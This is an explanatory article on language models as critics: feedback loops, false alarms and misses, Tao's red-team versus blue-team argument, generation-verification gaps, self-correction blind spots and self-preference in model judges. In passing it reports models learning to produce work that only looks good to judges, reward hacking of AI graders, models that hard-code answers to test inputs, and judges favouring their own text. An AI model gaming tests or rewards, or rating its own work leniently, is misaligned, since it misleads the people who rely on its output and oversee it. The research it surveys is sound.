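# Language models as critics: red-team and blue-team roles, feedback loops and their effect on quality

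## What is a model critic, and how does a feedback loop work?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on very large amounts of text. Developers use that ability to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. A language model can also read a finished piece of work and describe what is wrong with it, and a model used this way is called a critic. The producer of the work, called the generator, may be the critic itself, another model or a person. People who build such systems often call finding faults the red-team role and producing the work the blue-team role.

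People want model critics because models now produce code, documents and analyses faster than people can check them, as Song (2026) observes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Another reason is that developers often train models on human judgements of their output, and people cannot spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may then learn to produce work that looks good to human judges but contains errors they regularly overlook.

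A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work. It differs from a verdict, which is a yes or no, and from a score, which is a number. *Feedback Friction* (2025), a study of how well models use feedback, tests both verdicts and critiques. In one condition the model receives only "The answer is wrong!", and in others it receives an explanation of which step failed. Many systems combine these forms. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a system for building web applications. Its critic scores the work on several criteria, fails it if any score falls below a threshold, and writes detailed feedback on what went wrong.

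A revision is a new version that the generator, the critic or a person produces after a critique or a second look. A feedback loop is the cycle of producing, criticising and revising, repeated until a stopping rule is met.

### A complete example

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, split this cycle into separate tasks and trained models at OpenAI to do all of them. They worked mainly on topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. Their published example uses a first-person story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, which ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The model has to summarise the story's setting.

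| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | A summary | A medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
| Judge the answer | The above and the answer | Yes or no: does it have flaws? | Yes |
| Criticise | The same | A critique | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | The above and the critique | Yes or no: is it valid and helpful? | Yes |
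| Revise with the critique | The same | A new answer | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |
| Revise without a critique | Passage, question and answer | A new answer | Not shown |

With only the verdict in the second row, a reader would know that something was wrong but would have to search for it. The critique identifies the omission, which anyone can check against the last words of the passage, and shows the reviser what to change. The revised summary adds Minecraft and otherwise keeps nearly every word of the original, including two sentences on the king's character and the narrator's curiosity that arguably have little to do with setting. The critique did not mention those sentences. OpenAI's instructions asked for critiques that each point out a single issue, so a reviser can faithfully apply a valid critique and still leave other faults in place.

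The two judging tasks also yield scores. Saunders and colleagues take the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" and compute Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)). If "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.2, the score is 0.75. In the criticising task, the model must always write a critique, even of a perfect answer. The answer's score can therefore be used to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the critique's score to decide whether to keep it.

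OpenAI hired contractors to write questions and summaries, then criticise a model's summaries, then judge a model's critiques. They graded each critique as minor, medium, major or critical, each roughly twice as severe as the one below, and sorted critiques by whether the summary left something out, got something wrong or read badly. The training set for summarisation held about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques. The researchers used these to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

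Later work often adds reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs with higher rewards. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an output, which gives a score without an explanation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual way to train a reward model, using pairs of responses in which people have picked the better one.

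Any of these kinds of feedback can change a single answer or the model itself. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by how long the effect persists. A comment that step 3 of a calculation contains an error changes the current attempt but not the model. If a judgement that response A is better than response B is used as training data, it also changes the model's later answers.

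### False alarms and misses

A critic can report a fault that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to report one that does (a miss). Suppose a program contains ten faults, and a critic reports eight faults, six of them real. It has raised two false alarms and missed four faults. Its precision, the share of reported faults that are real, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real faults that it reports, is 6/10, or 60%.

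Now tell the same critic to mention everything that looks doubtful, and suppose it makes twenty reports, nine of them real. Recall rises to 90% and precision drops to 45%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a report costs the person who reads it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automatic code reviewer and give the quantity they want each comment to maximise:

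P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, catching a real fault early saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if its chance of being correct exceeds 37.5%. The eager critic above made twelve more reports than the cautious one and found three more faults, so its extra comments were right 25% of the time, and a developer in this example would be better off without them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore gave up some recall for precision in the reviewer that people use. For automatic checks during training, they prefer recall over precision, because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and some over-sensitivity is acceptable.

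Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing which faults the critic missed, so researchers often plant faults themselves. Song's test set has 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each. One of the critics, a fresh session of the model that wrote the material, averaged 27.1% recall, or between one and two of the five errors per review, with 31.5% precision. The precision figure is probably too low, because Song's scoring counts a genuine fault that nobody planted as a false alarm. An automatic matching rule decided what counted as a find, and no person audited it.

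### The choices in a loop

Anyone who builds a feedback loop has to choose a critic. The simplest choice is the generator itself, in the same conversation. The critic can also be the same model in a fresh session, which receives the work without the earlier conversation, or a different model. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), argues for the fresh session because a model's first output anchors its later judgements, models trained on human approval tend to agree rather than challenge, and performance falls as the text a model must read gets longer. Anthropic similarly found that its agents tended to praise their own work even when a human observer would have found it mediocre. Its engineers found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, though the separate critic was also lenient at first.

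The measured advantage is small so far. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Song's critics scored 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in a fresh one, while the best reviewer from another developer scored 32.3%. Neither the fresh session's lead over the same session nor the outside reviewer's lead over the fresh session was statistically significant. Song acknowledges that the surviving records for the same-model sessions cannot be checked against raw output. The paper has one author and has not been peer reviewed.

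The information a critic receives may well matter as much as which model it is. A code critic can receive only the changed lines, or it can have the whole codebase and permission to run the program. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a model the wider access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Anthropic's critic clicks through the running application as a user would. Some designs deliberately withhold information, such as the original request, so that the critic judges the work on its own merits. In Song's data, withholding information changed F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points depending on the reviewer, but Song did not test these differences for significance. When reading results, it is especially important to check whether the critic was given the correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, the critic sees the correct answer, and the worked solution where one exists.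 This suits the study's purpose of testing how well a model uses good feedback, but the results provide little evidence about critics that must find errors unaided.

In some loops, a person or program then decides which criticisms to accept. With OpenAI's code reviewer, the programmer decides, and Trębacz and colleagues report that 52.7% of its comments lead to a change in the code. A filter can help with the selection. Saunders and colleagues had the model write several critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. In *WinSyn* (2026), a system that generates test questions about company documents, a fixed program makes the pass or fail decision, and the critic's text only guides the next attempt. In the simplest loops, the generator acts on every criticism it receives, so a false alarm can lead it to change something that was right.

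The last choice is when to stop. Most loops run a fixed number of rounds, according to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026). The alternatives are to stop when the critic approves, when the text stops changing, or when its measured quality stops rising. In one example from the paper, a loop answers the question of whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera (the reference answer is no). The first draft was 16 words long and the fourth was 162. The loop stopped after four of its six allowed rounds because two successive revisions had barely changed the meaning, as measured by a program that turns each draft into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

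Across 60 test questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's work) than six fixed rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because the loop still averaged the full six rounds. The study used a small model to write and grade the answers, so the figures may not hold for stronger systems. *AstroReview* (2025), which reviews and revises proposals for telescope time, stops when successive drafts are nearly identical and the score has also settled, or after three rounds. Its designers had seen the generator respond to comments with superficial edits while the reviewer repeated much the same comments.

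A stopping rule also tends to determine which draft the user gets, and the last draft may not be the best. Anthropic ran 5 to 15 rounds per web design, and its engineer regularly preferred a draft from a middle round. In Shrivastava's study, picking the highest-scoring round for each question beat every practical stopping rule by a clear margin. Some of that gain would appear even if the drafts were equally good, because the scores are noisy and the highest of several is likely to be too high by chance.

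### Correct, helpful, better

Studies of critics measure different things under similar names. One is whether the critique is correct, which a program can sometimes check. For example, Saunders and colleagues trained models on sums of six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one. For summaries, they had to rely on human opinion, and their contractors agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques for helpfulness.

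A critique can be correct without helping a person judge the work. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, a correct remark about a typo in a private research notebook may take more attention than it is worth. A wrong but plausible remark can do harm, since a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Researchers can test whether critiques help by giving them to some evaluators and not to others, as Saunders and colleagues did with their contractors.

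Whether the final work improves depends on both the critic and the generator, which can ignore a sound critique or introduce a new error while acting on it. Testing whether the critique helped also requires the right comparison. A model told to improve its answer may do so without a critique, simply because it has had another attempt, so the task set includes revision without one. Saunders and colleagues compared revision with and without critiques, and compared both with using the extra computation to generate new answers and keeping the one that scores best.

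## How does red-team criticism differ from blue-team production?

The same language model can be a generator or a critic, so the two roles differ in the task and in the consequences of doing it badly. The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from exercises in which one group attacks and another defends. *The Red and Blue Teams* (Ozkaya and Diogenes) dates the idea to World War I. According to Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety*, the red team represented the Soviet Union in the US military's scenario exercises. Computer security specialists then borrowed the term for people who look for flaws in a network by imitating attackers.

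In computer security, the blue team is the staff who protect the network. In *What is blue team?*, an explainer for IBM, Downie lists some of their duties, such as finding and reducing vulnerabilities, auditing security regularly and teaching employees about threats, but her list does not include building the network.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, changed the meaning of the terms when he applied them to AI in a July 2025 post. His blue team builds the secure system, and his red team looks for holes in it. He observed that many proposals for using AI, such as having it write code, put it on the blue team. He suggested that because current tools are unreliable and opaque, they might do better on the red team, criticising the work of human experts without replacing it. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026)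 extends the terms beyond security to intellectual work in general. Blue-team tasks generate "new content and structures", and red-team tasks verify, test or maintain that content.

A security audit is blue-team work for Downie, because the defenders carry it out, and red-team work for Tao, because it examines something that already exists. The word "maintain" fits the new definition badly. Maintaining a program means changing it, and a change can break the program just as the original code could, so by Tao's argument such changes belong with production.

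### Red teaming a model

Among people who test AI systems, by contrast, red teaming usually means trying to make a model fail, typically by writing inputs that lead it to produce harmful output. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of people who do this work, a risk management expert describes it as testing in advance to keep harmful content from appearing, and compares it to content moderation. On one team of four, each member monitors a different set of keywords. Another participant reports that harmful content has become subtler, so an effective attack now requires specialised training of a model on adversarial material.

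Before a company releases a chatbot, a tester who red-teams it might look for messages that make it reveal private data. A critic in Tao's sense receives something finished, such as the chatbot's user manual, and lists what is wrong with it. The tester can't try every message, so a fruitless search shows little, but anyone can resend a successful message to see whether the chatbot fails again. The critic can read the whole manual, but any error it reports is only a claim until somebody checks the page. Developers fix the chatbot by retraining it or adding a filter, while a writer corrects the manual directly.

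Some tools combine testing and criticism. A code critic may run a program on hostile inputs and then describe the fault it found. Training games between an attacking model and a defending one are closer to testing, because the attacker searches for inputs that make the defender fail.

### The weakest-part argument

Tao's case for putting AI on the red team starts from the claim that a blue team's output is only as strong as its weakest link, which qsort quotes in *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*. A house with a locked door and an open window is insecure, and the lock may even do harm by making the owner feel safe. Tao makes the same point about proofs in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a 2026 keynote at Stanford, where he says the entire proof collapses if one collaborator gets a key step wrong and nobody reviews it.

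Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. Suppose a piece of work has 100 steps that must all be right, and the producer gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole work is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Criticism accumulates differently from production because each finding is useful on its own. In Tao's example, a report that contains a serious vulnerability and a trivial one is more useful than a report of the serious one alone. If one finding turns out to be wrong, the reader can discard it and the others keep their value. An unreliable contributor may therefore do less damage on the red team than on the blue team, provided that experienced members filter the findings.

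Tao argues that the blue team can accept unreliable contributors if the red team can catch almost all of their errors, but that unreliable critics add value only if they supplement more reliable critics rather than replace them. In the Stanford keynote, he applied the same rule to AI graders of proofs, which in his view can at best be an additional filter. His main worry was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task properly.

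Klowden and Tao use the argument to set a limit on the use of AI. They consider it relatively safe to have AI review human work for errors and possible improvements, but unsafe to trust AI with any structural blue-team work that the red team cannot verify. The red team can consist of people or of automated tools such as proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

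Verifying work requires more than criticising it. A critic that returns three complaints, or none, has not shown that everything else is right, whereas a proof assistant does show this, at least for the exact statement it receives. A language model that writes critiques would therefore not normally satisfy Klowden and Tao's condition by itself, even if its critiques are useful.

Tao has since described the limit as a sliding scale, saying in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* that the amount of AI one can profitably use is roughly proportional to how stringent one's verification is. When verification lags, unchecked work piles up. At Stanford, Tao described a backlog of about 20 AI-assisted solutions on a website for open mathematical problems, whose contributors said they had no time to check them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises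 an economics paper that expects a similar imbalance across the economy, as the cost of automating work falls exponentially while human capacity limits how cheaply anyone can verify it.

### Objections to the argument

Some work can survive a weak part. In *Tao on "blue team" vs. "red team" LLMs*, a discussion of the post, a commenter called ants_everywhere points out that even security systems often have layers, so an intruder who gets through a weak door may still have to get through a strong one. Tao accepts a version of this for science. In the Stanford keynote he says that most sciences can survive a data point that is slightly off, but that pure mathematicians don't build their arguments to be robust in that way. The weakest-part argument is therefore strong for a proof or a long calculation, but weak for a reading list, where one bad entry wastes a few minutes of the reader's time.

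Production can also accumulate as criticism does. The same commenter thinks AI is useful on both teams and describes blue-team work as basically brainstorming. If a model proposes twenty titles for an essay and nineteen are bad, the author can use the twentieth. This seems to require that a person can recognise and drop a bad contribution before anything else depends on it. People can often do this with critiques and rough ideas, but not with a critique that the generator acts on automatically.

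The argument also weakens as models become more reliable. If the producer in the example above gets each step right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the chance that all 100 steps are right rises from 37% to 90%. Tao's opinion of the models has risen too. He likened an OpenAI model to a mediocre graduate student in September 2024, but in March 2026 he considered current models "ready for primetime", according to *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own forum. Klowden and Tao offer their advice only for the medium term, and say that it would become obsolete if AI tools matched human experts in all practical respects. Even then, someone would have to verify that the tools were that reliable.

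### The effect on people's skills

Tao also prefers AI as a critic because he expects heavy reliance on it to weaken people's thinking, according to a column by the mathematician Ann Dooms in the newspaper *De Tijd*. He compares this to the way cars made travel easier but life more sedentary, which helps to explain the popularity of fitness centres. People who continually hand their problems to AI may perform better at first, but they lose the practice that builds judgement, patience and the ability to cope with failure. Eventually they may be unable even to begin a task without help.

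This makes using AI on the blue team more dangerous over time. If AI produces the work, the person has to be the red team, which requires the skill to evaluate and refine the whole result. A person who lets AI produce the work for years may lose that skill and no longer be able to meet Klowden and Tao's condition. Tao therefore recommends that people remain the creators, give AI specific tedious tasks, and use it as a critic.

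Dooms reports no measurements, so this is a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding. She describes today's models as highly accommodating and notes that their users meet very little disagreement, but she does not discuss the problem this poses for using them as critics. The deskilling argument may also apply to criticism, because a writer who always waits for a model to find the faults gets less practice at finding them.

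### What false alarms and misses cost

An invented example shows when an unreliable critic is worth having. Suppose a document contains 100 factual claims, 10 of them flawed, and a reader needs 10 minutes to check each claim against its source. A critic flags 7 of the flawed claims and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Of its 16 flags, 7 (44%) are correct, and the 84 claims it did not flag include 3 flawed ones.

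This critic is useful to a reader with little time, even though most of its flags are wrong. Checking the 16 flags takes 160 minutes and finds 7 flaws, or one every 23 minutes. Checking 16 random claims would find between one and two on average. Checking everything takes 1,000 minutes, or 100 minutes per flaw even if the reader misses nothing. Using the critic is better than not checking if catching a flaw saves more than about 23 minutes later.

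That figure depends heavily on the quality of the original document, so a critic that helps with a rough draft can waste the reader's time on a careful one. Suppose only 1 claim in 100 is flawed, and the same critic still flags 70% of flawed claims and 10% of sound ones. The reader then gets 9.9 false alarms on average for every 0.7 real finds, and spends about 151 minutes for each flaw found.

The outcome also depends on how the reader uses the flags. The table shows results for the earlier document with 10 flaws, on the assumption that the reader catches 9 in 10 flaws when checking everything, recognises every flaw the critic flags, and tends to miss different flaws from those the critic misses.

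| What the reader does | Reader's time | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 100 claims without a critic | 1,000 minutes | 1 |
| Checks only the 16 flagged claims | 160 minutes | 3 |
| Checks all 100 claims, then looks again at the flags | Up to 1,160 minutes | 0.3 on average |
| Pastes in the critic's corrections unread | Almost none | 3, plus up to 9 new ones |

A reader who checks only the flagged claims is falsely reassured. The critic found seven flaws, yet the document ends up with more flaws than it would have had without a critic, because the reader stopped looking at the other 84 claims. A reader who checks the flags and also does the full check ends up with the best document, which fits Tao's condition that unreliable critics should supplement reliable ones. Replacing the full check can still be sensible, since it saves 14 hours, but the reader should know that it leaves more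 flaws in the document.

If a critic has an independent 70% chance of spotting each of ten flaws, it will miss three on average and spot all ten only about 3% of the time. Whether the three remaining flaws matter depends on whether the work is only as good as its weakest part. Going from ten flaws to three greatly improves a list of separate facts, but a proof with three serious gaps still doesn't establish its conclusion.

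When a reader pastes a critic's corrections into a document, the critic is doing blue-team work. A critique only flags claim 40 as wrong, whereas a correction replaces it with new content that other people will rely on. Suppose a document has 10 flaws, and the critic flags seven of them along with nine sound claims. If it corrects all seven flawed claims but spoils all nine sound ones, the document ends up with 12 flaws. If it merely rewords most of the sound claims, the document improves. The reader cannot tell which has happened without checking the new text, so Klowden and Tao's condition applies to a suggested correction as much as to a first draft.

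Tao has proposed a rough measure for a pool of mathematical ideas, which multiplies the number of good ideas by the ratio of signal to noise, since a bad idea can waste more time than it saves. He calls this a massive oversimplification. Applied to critiques, with real flags as signal and false alarms as noise, the critic in the example scores 7 × 7/9, or about 5.4. A more eager critic that flags 9 of the flawed claims and 36 of the sound ones scores 9 × 9/36, or about 2.3. The cautious critic scores higher, but the measure leaves out the harm a missed flaw can do. If a missed flaw could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose, finding two more flaws may well justify 27 more false alarms.

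Correct findings also take time to deal with. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (2026) collects reactions to the software bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model found. Jacob Aron's reaction was that if patching is the bottleneck, "we're becoming less secure". Tao's example, in which a trivial finding makes a report more useful, depends on somebody having time to deal with both findings.

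### The dispute over AI-written tests

Software tests are contributions whose role changes over time. A test is a small program that runs another program on a known input and checks the result. Programmers who discussed Tao's post disagreed about whether to let language models write tests.

One programmer lets models add tests almost indiscriminately because a wrong test is easy to remove and a correct one adds value, which is typical red-team reasoning. The models often cover cases the programmer would have found tedious. For example, the programmer might write a single test in which every input to a function is bad, and the model adds tests in which only one input is bad. The models' tests occasionally catch serious bugs, but they often leave out the program's core functions, so the programmer still writes the most important tests by hand.

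A programmer with experience of old codebases called this approach extremely harmful. When a test added years ago suddenly fails, the team has to work out whether the program has a bug or the test was always wrong, and the person who knew may have left. Another programmer gave the example of a test that requests a web page and passes only if the server returns it directly. After a routine upgrade, the server first redirects the browser to a slightly different address. Users still get the same page, but the test fails over a detail nobody cared about, and a developer spends an afternoon dealing with it. Some programmers call such tests change detectors, because they show that something has changed but not whether the change matters.

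The two sides seem to be describing tests at different stages. When a developer runs a new test and looks at the result, the test works as a criticism, and the developer can throw it away. It becomes blue-team work once it joins a permanent collection that every later change must pass, because other people then rely on it and it is harder to remove.

Another programmer wanted the opposite arrangement, to write and understand all the tests personally and then let the model write the code freely. This fits Klowden and Tao's condition, since the person controls the check the AI's work must pass, but it is only as reliable as the tests. The programmer who liked AI-written tests had often seen models cheat by writing code that recognises the test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Tests also cover only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass every test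 and still be wrong.

Some of the programmers suggested ways to keep generated tests in the red-team role. One team has a person review every generated test and deletes any left unreviewed. Another programmer would keep generated tests separate from the tests experts wrote, and treat the generated ones almost like the output of a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large numbers of random inputs to see what breaks.

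## Can a model recognise its own mistakes?

A model can find a flaw in its own answer even though it failed to avoid that flaw when writing it. The usual explanation, which Saunders and colleagues also give, is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one.

One of their test tasks, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, shows why. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each naming three variables, some with a "not" in front. The solver must choose values that make at least one item in every clause true. With nine variables, as in their published example, there are 2^9 = 512 combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Checking a proposed solution is fast because it only requires reading down the list. In the example, the model makes a and f false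 and g true, which breaks the clause "not g, or f, or a". A critique that names this clause proves the answer wrong, and a reader can confirm it by looking up three values.

Another reason checking is easier for language models is that they write answers one word fragment at a time, so an early mistake can spoil the rest, whereas a check can end in a single yes or no. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, suggest that this difference makes facts easier to confirm than to state.

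### When checking is no easier

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can improve accuracy by filtering its own answers. They had a model write 128 answers to each question, had the same model judge every answer, and kept those it judged best. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus that of all the answers. If 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 50 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 60% to 71%, a gap of 11 points. If the model keeps the same share of right and wrong answers, the gap is zero.

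A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement. In the example, that is 11 of a possible 40 points, or 29%. On mathematics problems, this relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, at least when the model wrote out its reasoning before scoring an answer. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging.

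A model may be unable to check a solution even when checking is easy in principle. Song and colleagues gave several sizes of the Qwen-2 model 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Judging their own solutions barely helped the three smaller models, but it raised the largest one's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The researchers suggest that most models' training text includes people checking mathematics, but not sudoku.

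The argument can also fail when the model is missing a fact. If it never learned the year a bridge opened, rechecking its guess won't supply the year. Qwen-2 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) answered between 14% and 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and the gap was below one point for all of them.

Davidson and colleagues have since shown that a model with partial knowledge can sometimes recognise a correct answer it can't produce. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. They also tested GPT 5.4 on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

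These results are compatible with the trivia results. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just given, which it is probably less likely to reject. A model can also accept outdated facts when checking. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models produced only the new answer but still confirmed the old one, so a critic in this state would let an obsolete statement pass.

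People can recognise great prose that they couldn't write, so recognition may well be easier than production in matters of taste too, but a critic has no definite error to point to. Saunders and colleagues warn that when readers have different preferences, it may be impossible to write anything that nobody can criticise. Some practical questions are hard to check because they depend on other hard questions. Judging a plan to deal with climate change, for example, may require answers to complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

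### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A model may detect that an answer is poor without being able to tell anyone why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three ways of getting a summary from the same model:

- **Generator:** the model writes one summary.
- **Discriminator:** the model writes two, and the researchers keep the one that its own yes-or-no judgement rates as less likely to be flawed.
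- **Critique:** the model writes two and criticises both. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious fault.

People then rate the resulting summaries, for example from 1 to 7. Suppose the averages are 5.0 for the generator, 5.4 for the discriminator and 5.2 for the critique.

| Gap | In this example | What a positive gap means |
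|---|---|---|
| Generator to discriminator | 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4 | The model can tell its better answers from its worse ones |
| Generator to critique | 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2 | Its critiques help a person to pick the better answer |
| Critique to discriminator | 5.4 − 5.2 = 0.2 | It detects flaws that its critiques do not convey |

Across five models of increasing ability, the generator-discriminator and generator-critique gaps were positive, except where a model could not do the task at all. Larger models were also better at criticising their own output, even though their summaries were harder to fault. Contractors found something wrong with over 85% of the weakest models' summaries and under 70% of the best models'.

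The gap between critique and discriminator did not clearly close as models grew. For summaries, it was positive and about the same at every model size. It was also positive for 3-SAT, but negative for addition and a reading comprehension exam. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk with model size, while on the exam it moved the other way. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

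This gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A critic can guess at a fault and rely on the person to reject a bad guess, which helps explain why the gap can be negative. The discriminator can use clues that would make no sense as critiques, such as the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often have flaws. The ratings are also doubtful, since contractors found faults in 54% of the model's summaries on their own and in 78% when they could see its critiques.

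The result dates from 2022, and later studies have often measured something narrower. *CriticBench* (2024) measures critique ability by a model's verdicts on whether answers are right, partly because reliable human annotation is expensive. *Mind the Gap* also uses only verdicts, scores and comparisons. Neither shows how well newer models explain the flaws they detect.

### Blind spots for the model's own errors

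In all these experiments, someone asks the model to judge an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error without being asked, and whether it matters who appears to have made it. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. The model replies that this is incorrect. In the other, Tsui puts "The answer is 3" in the model's own reply and lets the model continue, and it stops without correcting the error.

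Tsui measures a model's blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of its accuracy when the error is its own to its accuracy when the error is the user's. Accuracies of 28.4% and 80%, for example, give a ratio of 0.355 and a blind spot of 64.5%. That was the average blind spot for 14 open models, none of them reasoning models (models trained to write out long working before they answer). The tests ranged from trivial questions to 448 problems in which language models had made real errors. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

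The error is worded identically in both conditions, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. Tsui blames the training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the median example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Training one model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Just adding "Wait" after the planted error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

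The two conditions also differ in that the model responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but is still in the middle of a turn when the error is in its own reply. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the model's role in the conversation and does not claim that models react to authorship itself.

The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, though they must have had the knowledge to catch at least that many. Natural errors often agree with what a model has learned, unlike the planted error 1 + 1 = 3, which a model would hardly ever write unprompted.

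*RealCritic* (2025) argues that a self-critic has the same knowledge and potential biases as the generator. For example, a model that mishears a word in a recording while answering will probably mishear it again while checking. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) provides some evidence for this by testing critics on reasoning about sound recordings. Only two of the models scored better on their own reasoning than on other models', and some of the best critics overall did substantially worse on their own.

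### Do models favour their own text?

A critic might also be too generous to its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who the other writer was. The researchers asked every question twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, because GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%.

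All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and differences in quality can't fully explain this. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's only because they were better, GPT-3.5 should prefer them too. The two models' preferences for their own work would then add up to 100%, but the total was higher for every pair of models.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and across the trained models, those that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly. The researchers also labelled each summary with the name of the model that wrote it, then swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as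 theirs, but on the other the swap had no clear effect. Recognition may therefore contribute to the preference, though the researchers accept that a correlation doesn't prove it.

Later studies tried to separate bias from good judgement. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgements of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models is legitimate, because their answers are better. But when stronger models get an answer wrong, they favour it more than weaker models favour their own wrong answers.

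Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that answered a question wrongly is probably unsure about it, and may choose its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On general requests for help, one Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. On a reading test, a Llama model favoured its own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers. But on the general requests, a Gemma model still favoured its own inferior answers over other models' by 22.9 points.

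About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance under this test, so self-preference seems real in some models but smaller than the earlier figures suggested. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this. If much of the apparent bias reflects uncertainty, replacing the judge with another model for which the question is equally hard may not help much. The replacement may be biased too, because some judges also favour models from their own family, according to the review of earlier work in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

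### Signs of error detection inside the network

Tsui also examined how two of the models, from the Llama and Qwen families, represent errors internally. A model represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, and these numbers differed consistently between a user's error and the model's own. Shifting the numbers towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" also led to more corrections but hardly moved the numbers in that direction, so self-correction seems to work in at least two ways.

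Phan, Nguyen and colleagues reported in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026) that reasoning models can recover from an error without mentioning it. They planted a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's working and let the model continue. In one case the working carried the mistake through to a result of $20, but the final answer was the correct $18.

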